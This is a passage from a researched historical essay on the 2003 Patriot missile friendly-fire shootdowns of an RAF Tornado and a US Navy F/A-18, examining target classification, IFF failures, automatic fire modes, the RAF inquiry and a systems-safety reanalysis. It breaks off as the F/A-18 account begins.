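# The Patriot Friendly-Fire Shootdowns of 2003 and the Limits of Operator Supervision

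## How a Patriot battery identifies and engages a target

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two aircraft from their own coalition. In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending to an air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Later in the campaign, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Both times, the system had reported an incoming missile that did not exist, and nobody who could have stopped the engagement did so. The incidents raise the question of what a human supervisor could have known and done in the time available.

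The equipment largely determines how a Patriot battery identifies and engages a target, including which steps the computer carries out, what the crew sees of them, and at what points a person can intervene.

### The battery, its crew and its headquarters

Patriot entered service in the 1980s as a defence against aircraft, and from 1988 the Army upgraded it to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. The fighting unit is the battery, or "fire unit". It has one radar, one engagement control station, a power plant, an antenna mast and eight launchers, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of the US Army's air defence handbook from shortly before the war. The radar searches for targets, tracks them, interrogates them by IFF and guides Patriot's own missiles. It covers only a sector of the sky. The launchers stand at a distance and receive commands by fibre-optic cable or radio.

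About 90 soldiers run a battery, but very few of them take part in an engagement. *Patriot*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the control station as the only manned component. Two to four people sit there at two consoles. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks that the rules of engagement (the orders on when a crew may fire) permit a launch. The tactical control assistant carries out the launch command. A communications operator monitors communications with headquarters and the other batteries.

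Battalion headquarters has a similar vehicle with two consoles, one for the tactical director, who directs all the batteries' engagements, and one for an assistant. A panel between them shows every battery's status. Headquarters mainly adds a wider view. It can exchange data with the brigade above it and with the Air Force's control system, and it receives intelligence and early warning. A battery's data equipment works only in Patriot's internal format, so its crew has to get this information through battalion.

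Headquarters can also forbid a launch. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), the U.S. Army's field manual for these units, told commanders to expect tight central control of their fire whenever friendly air forces had air superiority, to prevent fratricide (killing one's own or allied forces by mistake). But the manual also prescribed "management by exception", under which controllers step in only to stop a prohibited engagement instead of directing each one. That works if the controller sees the problem in time and can reach the battery.

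According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery that shot down the Tornado was operating "autonomously". The investigators meant that it lacked its normal links to battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew reached battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal (2004), a trade news outlet, reported this as "autonomous mode", which a reader today could easily take to mean that the machine fires by itself. In Army usage, the word describes a unit's relation to its headquarters. *Theater High Altitude Area Defense System*, the handbook's chapter on a companion system, lists "autonomous" beside "centralized" and "decentralized" as modes of control. A battery operating autonomously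 still has its crew at the consoles, but the crew lacks most of the outside information that would help it question what its screen shows.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) uses "autonomy" differently, reserving it for a system that runs without human guidance or any chance for a person to intervene. His term "near-autonomous operations" refers to the computer, not the radio links. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years.

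### Patriot's task in 2003

Patriot can engage aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, but its role in Iraq was narrower. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, described that role as defence against tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that burn their fuel early and then fall along a ballistic arc. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. A Patriot radar must transmit to work, which exposes it to these missiles, and a battery has only one radar, so a single hit can put the whole battery out of action.

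The deployment included up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four coalition nations. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

Under these orders, whether a crew could fire depended largely on how the track was labelled. Under the Army's 1997 manual, batteries in a defence designed purely against ballistic missiles could engage aircraft only when higher authority directed it. A battery could fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The battery was there to stop ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission from above. A crew therefore needed direction from a higher headquarters to fire at a Tornado labelled as an aircraft, but if the computer labelled the same Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire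 without that direction and still be following the rules.

### From radar echo to classification

When the radar detects an object descending towards the battery, the computer joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position and movement, and a symbol appears on the consoles. The crew works from the track because it cannot see the object. A track usually corresponds to a real object, but electromagnetic interference can produce a false one. Hawley attributes the apparent ballistic missile in the F/A-18 case to such interference.

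The computer then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile or another type of object by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with programmed criteria. Someone has to choose how broad those criteria should be. Broad criteria catch unfamiliar types of missile, but they can also match an aircraft that briefly flies like one, for instance during a descent. Narrowing them reduces that risk but may cause the system to miss a missile.

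At this stage a person can do little except judge whether the result makes sense. In Hawley's chart of the decision cycle, the radar "detects and classifies", then humans "apply outside information and context". That includes whether anyone else has reported a missile launch, whether friendly aircraft are due back along this route, and whether the enemy has a weapon that flies like this. The radar echo contains none of this information, so it has to come from briefings, the crew's knowledge of the theatre, or headquarters.

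A Patriot crew can also wait before firing. The computer keeps updating the track and may reclassify it, because an aircraft that levels off or turns no longer looks like a missile. The British investigators thought the Tornado would probably have been reclassified this way if the Patriot crew had held its fire. But waiting is dangerous if the track really is a missile aimed at the battery.

### Identification, and what silence means

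Deciding whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown is a separate step, which the military calls identification. It relies mainly on IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station or another aircraft transmits a radio question and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft replies automatically. IFF has five modes, which can run in parallel or alone. The two relevant to the shootdowns are Mode 1, which is unencrypted and which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and Mode 4, which is encrypted so that a correct reply is hard to fake. For either mode to work, the battery needs the current codes in its interrogator, and the aircraft's equipment must be working, switched on and correctly set.

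A correct Mode 4 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the absence of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The Army's own procedures reflected this. In *FM 44-46*, a manual for crews with shoulder-fired missiles, the gunner presses a switch and listens. A correct Mode 4 reply produces a tone that means a positive friend. If that reply does not come, the set tries again in Mode 3, and a correct reply there produces a longer tone that means a possible friend. The set has no tone for "hostile", and a wrong reply, or none, produces a string of short beeps that means "unknown".

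A track may fail to reply to a battery's identification query for several reasons. Enemy aircraft and false tracks do not reply, and missiles carry no equipment to reply with. A friendly aircraft will also be silent if its power supply has failed or if the battery asks in a mode for which the aircraft holds no codes. How much a crew should treat silence as evidence that a track is hostile therefore depends on how often friendly equipment fails and how much of the traffic overhead is friendly, and neither figure appears on a console.

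According to the Ministry of Defence, the lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics Patriot's computer used to recognise a hostile missile. A crew that sees a missile symbol and then notes that the track has not replied may treat the missing reply as a second, independent piece of evidence, although it helped to produce the symbol.

### One track in two modes

Once the computer has classified a track and found no sign that it is friendly, a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it.

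In either mode, the computer might classify a track as a ballistic missile heading for a defended area. No IFF reply has come, which is what one would expect from a missile. Up to this point, the crew can see the same symbol and the same geometry in both modes. The modes differ in what happens after each choice the crew might make.

| The crew... | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
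| agrees that it is a missile | authorises the engagement, and Patriot fires | need do nothing, and Patriot fires |
| cannot tell, and does nothing yet | no launch; a real missile may get through | Patriot fires; a friendly aircraft may be in danger |
| concludes that the track is wrong | withholds authorisation, and nothing happens | must halt the engagement before launch, or abort the missile in flight |

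A confident crew gets the result it wants in either mode if it acts in time. The modes differ in the middle row, where a crew is unsure, distracted or slow. Patriot then holds fire in semi-automatic mode and launches in automatic mode. CSIS describes Patriot as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a human. That description fits semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode even the final decision requires no human action.

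*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation to air defence. At level 1 the operator does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the operator. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to level 5 and its automatic mode to level 6. Hawley thinks the switch from one to the other was a large step, even though the levels are adjacent. He argues that in semi-automatic mode Patriot still worked like older air defence systems, with an operator "in the loop" who made the decisions. In automatic mode the operator moved to supervisory control, monitoring the machine as it did the work and intervening when needed. His main complaint is that the automatic mode,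 which engineers had adapted from an earlier defence against nuclear missiles, was close to all-or-nothing. It had few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the engagement logic as it ran.

Crews use automatic mode mostly for its speed. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about the mode, accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to work through by hand, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode" in both wars with Iraq. The case for automatic mode rests on that threat. It is much weaker when the sky is full of friendly aircraft with a few missiles among them, and a battery in 2003 had to deal with both missiles and friendly aircraft through the same radar and consoles.

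Commanders could also control firing through the launchers, which can be set to "standby" or "ready". With every launcher at standby, a battery can remain in automatic mode without firing, which gives people time for a second look. But if the computer is already holding a target, an order to bring a launcher to ready is in effect an order to fire, even though it sounds preparatory. The F/A-18 engagement began this way.

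The time for any of this is short. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute in which to decide.

### After launch

The computer sends the launch command to a launcher, the radar picks up the departing missile, and a two-way data link opens between the radar and the missile. The next steps depend on the type of interceptor. Patriot units used two types in 2003 and fired the older one in most engagements.

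A computer on the ground steers the PAC-2 (Patriot Advanced Capability) missile close to the target. The ground radar illuminates the target, and the missile picks up the reflection and relays it to the ground by data link, a method called track-via-missile. A proximity fuse sets off a fragmentation warhead of about 90 kilograms when the missile is close enough, so the missile does not need to hit the target.

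The PAC-3, which first saw combat in 2003, destroys its target by flying into it. Hitting a ballistic missile directly requires very fine course corrections just before impact, so the PAC-3 has its own radar seeker and 180 small rocket motors near its nose. It weighs 312 kilograms, about a third as much as a PAC-2, and a launcher can carry sixteen PAC-3s instead of four PAC-2s.

A PAC-3 fired at a false track still flies to the predicted point and searches there with its own radar seeker, which can lock on to a nearby aircraft. According to Hawley, the Navy F/A-18 was lost because the computer sent the missile after a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the jet was close to where that ballistic missile should have been.

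An operator can still abort a missile in flight, but a good reason to do so requires new information before impact, such as a change in the track, a late IFF reply or a call from headquarters. Otherwise, the operator has only a few seconds to reconsider the evidence that led to the launch, namely the symbol on the display and the lack of an IFF reply.

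## The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado

Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was flying Tornado ZG710, with Flight Lieutenant David Williams as his navigator. Both belonged to IX (B) Squadron, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* notice, and they were returning from a raid on south-west Baghdad. The RAF's inquiry into their deaths found eight contributory factors, some in the Patriot battery, some in the aircraft, and some in the headquarters above both.

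### The last minutes of the flight

The Ministry of Defence published the official sequence of events in May 2004. Before engine start, ground crew confirmed that the aircraft's IFF worked. The mission over Iraq went as planned. On re-entering Kuwaiti airspace, the two men did their checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados, and Main had just begun his descent towards Ali Al Salem air base.

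A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. An IFF interrogation brought no reply, and the track met all the classification criteria. The crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. The Patriot missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Neither man aboard had tried to eject. Accounts differ over the date because the strike happened at 23:48 on 22 March Greenwich time, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait.

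Press reports add distances, but these are inconsistent. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) says the descent began at 23,000 feet and the aircraft was about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. That implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound, which is hard to believe of a bomber keeping to the published approach speed. *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (BBC News, 2006) gives 16 miles as the distance to the air base. Someone probably combined the distance to the runway with the minute the battery's crew had to decide.

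### How the Board worked

An RAF Board of Inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army, and the two shared information openly. The Board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel. It said its account was accurate in large part because of the Army's co-operation.

The inquiry took 12 months, against a Ministry of Defence target of 14 weeks, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* of 2007. The Board was delayed while it waited for QinetiQ, a British defence research company, to study the Tornado's IFF system. It also had trouble getting American technical data in a format that British systems could read. Publication took two more months while the ministry notified the next of kin.

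The Ministry of Defence's public account of the inquiry, *Military aircraft accident summary* (2003), is six pages long. It explains that the Air Staff writes these summaries in non-technical language for lay readers once the full inquiry has ended. It therefore gives the Board's conclusions with little of the testing behind them. That omission matters most for the claims that the IFF had lost power and that the computer would probably have changed its classification of the Tornado.

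The Board did not rank its eight factors. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, picked out three: the failed IFF, the wide missile criteria, and the rules of engagement.

### The criteria, the rules and the training

Patriot's programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. ZG710's flight profile met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent towards the base. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

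Narrower criteria also carry a risk, since a computer that checks only for known Iraqi missiles could miss one that nobody knew Iraq had. The Board evidently thought this the smaller danger. Events supported that judgment. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems throughout the war. The crew could not have known that on the third day of the air strikes. But the Board based its standard on what the coalition knew about Iraq beforehand, and whoever set up the system for this theatre could have applied that knowledge before the crew started operating it.

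The Board found that the rules of engagement did too little to stop Patriot from labelling a friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, or to stop a crew from then firing at it. This wording is loose, because orders to a crew can govern only the decision to fire, not how software classifies a track. The criticism makes sense for the decision to fire, since the rules allowed the crew to act on the computer's label and a missing IFF reply. A stricter rule might have required one further sign from outside the battery, such as a report of an Iraqi aircraft in a position to launch an anti-radiation missile. The published findings include no proposed wording for such a rule.

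The third factor was firing doctrine and training. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, for reasons that go back well before 2003. The Board called this crew "fully trained", but found that the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the threats specific to Iraq or on how to recognise a false alarm. Flight International (2004), reporting the findings, described the operators as "newly trained", and The Times called them inexperienced. Neither description appears in the published summary, although The Times had spoken to British defence officials. All three accounts can be right, because a new crew could have completed every course the Army required without ever practising the judgement it needed that night.

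### The missing communications equipment

The neighbouring battery that relayed the crew's radio calls had voice and data links to battalion headquarters, but the battery that fired had none of its own. The Board identified two consequences of this.

First, the crew lacked the widest possible picture of the airspace. The RAF Board thought a better picture would probably have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. That would have required someone outside the battery to know that the track was a returning Tornado, and the information to reach the consoles in under a minute. It seems plausible that someone knew, since the coalition had planned the sortie, but it is less certain that the information would have arrived in time. The Defense Science Board, as quoted by MIT Technology Review, found that Patriot batteries had little or no contact with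 systems such as AWACS, the radar aircraft that were tracking friendly planes, and that a battery "can be very much alone". Even a fully equipped battery might therefore have learned less than the RAF Board assumed.

Second, the Board believed that the missing links might have made it harder for the battery to obtain IFF codes. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1. The Board concluded that the lack of these codes made the accident more likely.

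That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Board's most likely explanation for the aircraft's silence, a failed power supply. If one supply fed the Tornado's whole transponder, the equipment that replies to IFF signals, its failure would have silenced Mode 1 along with Mode 4. The codes could have saved the aircraft only if Mode 1 still worked, and the published findings do not establish whether it did.

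### The fault aboard the aircraft

The ground check before engine start covered only Mode 4, as the procedures of the time required. An RAF Regiment unit equipped with Rapier short-range air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft. The unit neither reported ZG710 nor logged a fault. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission.

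The Board ruled out external damage and ruled out that the navigator had switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. That left a fault that the two men did not know about. The investigation revealed that certain power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The Times reported that there should have been a warning light, but that the power failure had disabled it too.

The Board concluded, mainly by elimination, that a power failure was the most likely explanation for the IFF fault, and it recommended further research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The finding that the IFF was not replying is firmer, because the battery's interrogation went unanswered and there was no firm evidence that the IFF replied to any other interrogation. The Board had no doubt that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

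### The route, the instructions and the inquest

ZG710 followed the published speed and height procedures for a return to Ali Al Salem. The procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. The Board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if they had.

The command arrangements help explain this oversight. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia co-ordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The land commander at Camp Doha in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's ground-based air defence, including Patriot. Liaison officers connected the two. The Board listed "a breakdown in planning and communication" among the contributory factors but did not say in its summary who failed to tell whom.

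The last contributory factor the Board listed was misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. This is puzzling because the Board had also found that Main and Williams did not know their IFF had failed, so they had no reason to follow those instructions. Perhaps the Board used "contributory" for any weakness that made such an accident more likely. If so, its list includes both conditions that helped cause this loss and other defects it found during the inquiry.

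The inquest drew on much the same facts and reached harsher conclusions. Andrew Walker, an assistant deputy coroner in Oxfordshire, held the hearing on 30 and 31 October 2006, according to a table deposited with UK Parliament (2011). He recorded narrative verdicts, which describe how someone died instead of giving a short conclusion such as accidental death. Walker called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and blamed "glaring failures" for the computer's classification of the Tornado, according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*. BBC News reported that he found the battery's crew inadequately trained.

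Walker also criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path. The Board had treated the same conflict as a fault in the route. The difference matters because a battery must be placed where it can cover the troops it protects, whereas an approach path can often be rerouted. Neither the Board's summary nor the press reports of the inquest show that anyone compared moving the battery with moving the route. Walker was judging known facts, and his remarks add little new evidence about the engagement.

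### The recommendations

The Board made twelve recommendations, five of which appear in the summary. It recommended that the RAF research the failure modes and reliability of the Tornado's IFF, and that planners and operators co-ordinate their use of airspace more closely. It also recommended that the American boards receive the full report, that British liaison officers at US Central Command follow up on what the Americans did, and that the ministry use the report in its wider study of lessons from the war.

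The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, also recommended better liaison over airspace and a modified IFF installation in which every kind of failure would trigger the cockpit warning. He also wanted every aircraft to complete a "positive challenge and response" check with a control authority after take-off.

This last proposal requires a positive check, in which an aircraft passes only if someone hears its reply, so silence cannot be mistaken for a pass. On the night of the accident, the Rapier unit reported nothing, which could have meant either that ZG710 had passed its check or that it had never had one.

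None of the published recommendations called for changes to Patriot. Four of the eight factors concerned American criteria, rules, training and code-loading, and a fifth concerned the deployment of an American battery without its equipment. A British board could do little about these five beyond sending its report to the Army and having liaison officers follow up.

The ministry had also printed 60,000 cards to make troops more aware of combat identification, but logistical problems prevented their distribution. The Public Accounts Committee thought the cards could have helped prevent any of the British friendly-fire incidents. This is hard to believe for the Tornado, because the crew that fired was American, had a missile symbol in front of it and could not see the aircraft.

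### Safeguards that failed together

Several safeguards were meant to prevent a Patriot battery from firing on ZG710. The computer classified the track, an IFF interrogation followed, and the rules of engagement set a condition for firing. The aircraft had a warning light, and there was a procedure for returning without IFF. The Patriot crew could also ask headquarters. Two faults were enough to defeat most of these safeguards because they were not independent. If they had been, they would have been very unlikely to all fail on the same night.

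The first was in the aircraft. The Board thought the transponder had most likely lost power, which would have stopped ZG710 from answering IFF interrogations and also kept the warning light dark. Without a warning, the airmen had no reason to use the procedure for a failed IFF, which might have kept them clear of the battery or alerted somebody to their approach.

The Tornado's lack of an IFF response counted against it twice, first in the computer's classification and again in the crew's IFF check. The crew's check queried the same failed equipment, so it did not independently confirm the classification, although it could appear to.

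Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly aircraft fails to answer one interrogation in a hundred. If each failure were independent, caused by something like a garbled signal, two in a row would happen once in ten thousand times, and a second silence would be strong evidence that the aircraft was not friendly. But if the cause is a dead transponder, an aircraft that misses the first interrogation will also miss the second, so the chance of two silences is still one in a hundred. Repeating the interrogation therefore protects friendly aircraft only against brief faults.

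That left the flight profile as the only evidence in the battery that did not depend on IFF, and it was weak. The criteria were broad enough to match an aircraft starting an ordinary descent, and the published approach did not steer aircraft away from the batteries. ZG710 was the RAF's only loss of the war, so the lead Tornado of the pair survived. If the lead aircraft flew much the same approach, a working transponder may have been the only thing that kept Patriot's computer from classifying it as an anti-radiation missile.

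The second fault was the missing communications equipment, which limited the crew's view of the airspace, slowed its contact with battalion and may have kept the Mode 1 codes from arriving. The rules of engagement could not make up for these faults because they relied on the label and the missing reply, which could both be misleading for the same reason.

### Whether waiting would have saved the aircraft

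The operator could still have declined to fire, and the Board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified ZG710. This is the Board's most important statement about what human supervision could have achieved, because waiting required no new equipment and no call to headquarters.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a Tornado bound for a runway must eventually turn, slow down or level off. But that change had to come before the crew's last chance to intercept a real missile, and the summary does not give the launch time more precisely than the minute, or the time at which the Tornado would have stopped meeting the criteria. Nor does it explain how the Board arrived at the word "probably". Investigators might have run the recorded track through Patriot's software, which would be good evidence, or reasoned from the planned approach, which would be weaker.

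Delay was also risky if the track was real, because losing the radar would have exposed the troops the battery protected to the ballistic missiles that Iraq was launching at Kuwait. According to FlightGlobal, three days after the loss of ZG710 (by the Greenwich date), Patriot targeted a US Air Force F-16, which then fired on a Patriot radar. This was friendly fire, but it shows how exposed a transmitting radar was.

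The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the chance that the track is a real missile, *r* the chance that a short wait exposes a friendly aircraft, and *q* the additional chance that the wait lets a real missile through. Let *F* be the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft and *M* the cost of losing the radar. Assuming that a shot at a friendly aircraft would kill its crew, waiting is better when

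(1 − *p*) × *r* × *F* > *p* × *q* × *M*.

If the two losses are equally bad, and waiting would identify a friendly aircraft 70 per cent of the time but add 30 percentage points to the risk from a real missile, then waiting is the better choice whenever *p*, the probability that the target is a missile, is below 70 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a crew with serious doubts should often wait, even at considerable risk to itself. At *p* = 95 per cent, the same formula strongly favours an immediate launch, which is why a crew without doubts fires.

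The case for waiting therefore depended on how likely the crew thought a real missile was. The Board's criticism of the criteria implies that the true chance was low, given what the coalition knew about Iraq's weapons. But the crew had a missile symbol, an unanswered interrogation and training to trust the system, and nothing at the console suggested otherwise. It had also had little practice with false alarms, so it may not have known to watch for a bend in the flight path. Waiting was physically possible, but the crew would have seen it as the better choice only if someone had told it beforehand how weak the evidence on its screen could be.

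### McCarthy's reanalysis

McCarthy (2013) reanalyzed the case in his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, using a method devised by his supervisor, the engineer Nancy Leveson. Traditional accident analysis traces a chain of events, each causing the next, and tends to stop at a broken part or an operator's mistake. Leveson argues that in complex systems an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, because the components interact in ways that nobody has controlled.

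Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process), treats safety as a control problem. Each level of an organisation sets constraints on the level below and needs feedback on whether they hold. Each controller, human or machine, works from a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. Accidents most often occur when that picture no longer matches reality. CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) applies the model to past accidents. The analyst identifies the hazard, the constraints that should have contained it, and who was responsible for each constraint. The analyst then works upwards from the physical event, asking at every level why the decisions seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

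McCarthy worked through seven levels.

| Level | What failed | Mistaken belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot battery | No Mode 1 codes, no data link, broad missile criteria | Mode 4 was enough to pick out friendly aircraft |
| Tornado crew | No warning of the IFF fault | The IFF was working |
| RAF air wing | Checked only Mode 4 before take-off; no check in flight | The cockpit would show any later fault |
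| Patriot battalion | Let the battery rely on one source of identification; did not have the criteria narrowed | Possibly, that the missing links would not hinder identification |
| Land command | Did not give batteries a full picture of the air | None given |
| Air command | Ignored Patriot positions in the approach procedures | None given |
| Combined headquarters | Incomplete policies on IFF checks, missile criteria and shared airspace | Checks on the ground were enough |

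His central finding is that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. This follows directly from the Board's facts. The battery had no Mode 1 codes and no data from headquarters, so a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder had no other way to identify itself in time. McCarthy adds that someone above the crew allowed the battery to operate with one source because the troops at Camp Doha needed protection. He could not establish whether battalion had considered the danger to friendly aircraft.

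He also noticed a weakness in how air forces check IFF. If the people who load an aircraft's codes test it with those same codes, they can confirm that the equipment works but not that the codes are correct. He therefore recommended that an independent party verify the codes, and that controllers interrogate each aircraft again whenever it passes from one authority to another.

Much of the rest of McCarthy's account is inference. He interviewed nobody, and only two of the five works he cited, the ministry's summary and the Defense Science Board's report, concern the shootdown. He therefore inferred his column of mistaken beliefs from what people did, and he marks it as tentative only for the battalion. He placed the battery near Camp Doha, but the ministry's summary puts only the land commander's headquarters there, and The Times put the battery on the border with Iraq. He described ZG710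 as making a "combat landing", staying high and then diving steeply towards the runway, whereas the Board wrote only that it had begun its descent and was following the published procedures.

Two of McCarthy's inferences deserve more weight. He argued that the voice relay would have been too slow for the crew to check with battalion during the engagement. The Board did not go that far, but he is probably right, because the crew had about a minute and would have had to go through another battery. He also pointed out that the relay was adequate for messages that were not urgent. Battalion could have used it beforehand to tell the crew to narrow the missile criteria, a change he believed the crew could have entered by hand. The crew could have received and entered the Mode 1 codes the same way, although passing secret settings by voice through a third party may have raised problems that he did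 not discuss.

McCarthy wanted the Army to train crews to identify targets independently of the computer and to override it when it was wrong, but such training is limited by the information available to the battery. It can teach an operator what a descending aircraft looks like on the display and how it differs from a missile a few seconds later. Without Mode 1, data links or a quick line to headquarters, however, even a sceptical operator could see only the same track and do little except wait for it to change.

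McCarthy also asked why nobody had noticed earlier that ZG710's transponder was not replying. Controllers normally interrogate aircraft as they enter controlled airspace, but he found no mention of anyone doing so or reporting a missing reply. The answer depends on when the fault began, which the Board could not establish. The lack of firm evidence that the Tornado ever replied does not prove that it never did. A single positive check could have exposed a fault present from take-off long before the aircraft came near a Patriot battery. If the transponder failed on the way home, only a check on the return leg or a working warning light could have alerted Main and Williams.

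## The American investigations of the F/A-18 shootdown

After the loss of the Tornado, American commanders required a person to make Patriot launchers ready before they could fire. On 2 April 2003 an officer gave that order, apparently without meaning to fire, and two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier.

The published evidence is thinner than for the Tornado. US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, released only a summary of its investigation, now known mainly from press reports such as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley, who later discussed the case with officers from the Army's own inquiry, gave an account in 2017. The third account is *Blue On Blue* (2004) by Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion concerned. He had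 left the battalion by 2 April, the night of the shootdown, and relied on unnamed Army sources for what happened.

### The days between the losses

On Monday 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. Central Command said the missile had damaged the radar and caused no American casualties, according to Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003). By local dates, this was the day after the Tornado was lost, although FlightGlobal put the gap at three days.

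Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot who attacked the radar might have mistaken it for an Iraqi one. The Air Force also called the attack accidental, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. But the article also quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis" and was glad they had one radar fewer.

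The Patriot crew's actions are less clear. UPI (2003) relayed a newspaper report that the soldiers had taken cover from artillery and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was supervising it. But Riggs, who was nearby, recalled in an article archived by the AI Incident Database that everyone mistook the F-16's missile for an Iraqi mortar attack. The artillery in the newspaper report could be the same explosion, which the report would then have placed a few minutes too early.

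Central Command publicly treated the Tornado and F-16 incidents as unrelated and denied that the F-16 incident showed a fault in Patriot. OODA Loop (2003) reported that by 31 March the command was considering a software problem, among other explanations. A British commander, Group Captain Simon Dobb, had already told his crews that the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement".

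According to Hawley, after the Tornado shootdown commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but had their launchers put on standby, apparently because they wanted a "second look" before any launch. He does not say who gave the order or give its exact date, and he is the only source for it as a deliberate policy. Central Command's summary supports him indirectly, since it describes headquarters ordering a battery to "launch status", which would have been unnecessary if the launchers were already there.

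### False missiles on the screens

The battalion that fired on White already knew that its screens could be wrong. Shortly after Riggs and his colleagues joined it at Camp Virginia in Kuwait, they watched soldiers in its operations centre follow the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. Soldiers told the reporters that the battalion had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

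According to Riggs, the system sometimes labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, but more often it displayed a missile where there was nothing. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) cites his reporting that such "ghost" tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, and that soldiers trying to check them with other batteries had only faulty mobile phones. An Army report quoted by CBS News also described the problem at "various Patriot locations".

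The soldiers tried to get help. An officer wrote daily reports for higher command, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise on them. According to an internal Army report, which the Army mistakenly posted on a public website, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the war, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, said nobody had told the Navy's aircrew either.

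Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, whose training had given it little practice with false alarms, the battalion that shot down White had seen many of them. It lacked a quick way to tell a false missile from a real one. It also had good reason to fear real missiles, because intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads around the Karbala Gap, the narrow passage on the route to Baghdad where White was flying.

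### The night of 2 April

White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the USS Kitty Hawk. Central Command dates his death to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-contributed entry, puts it at 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April in Greenwich time.

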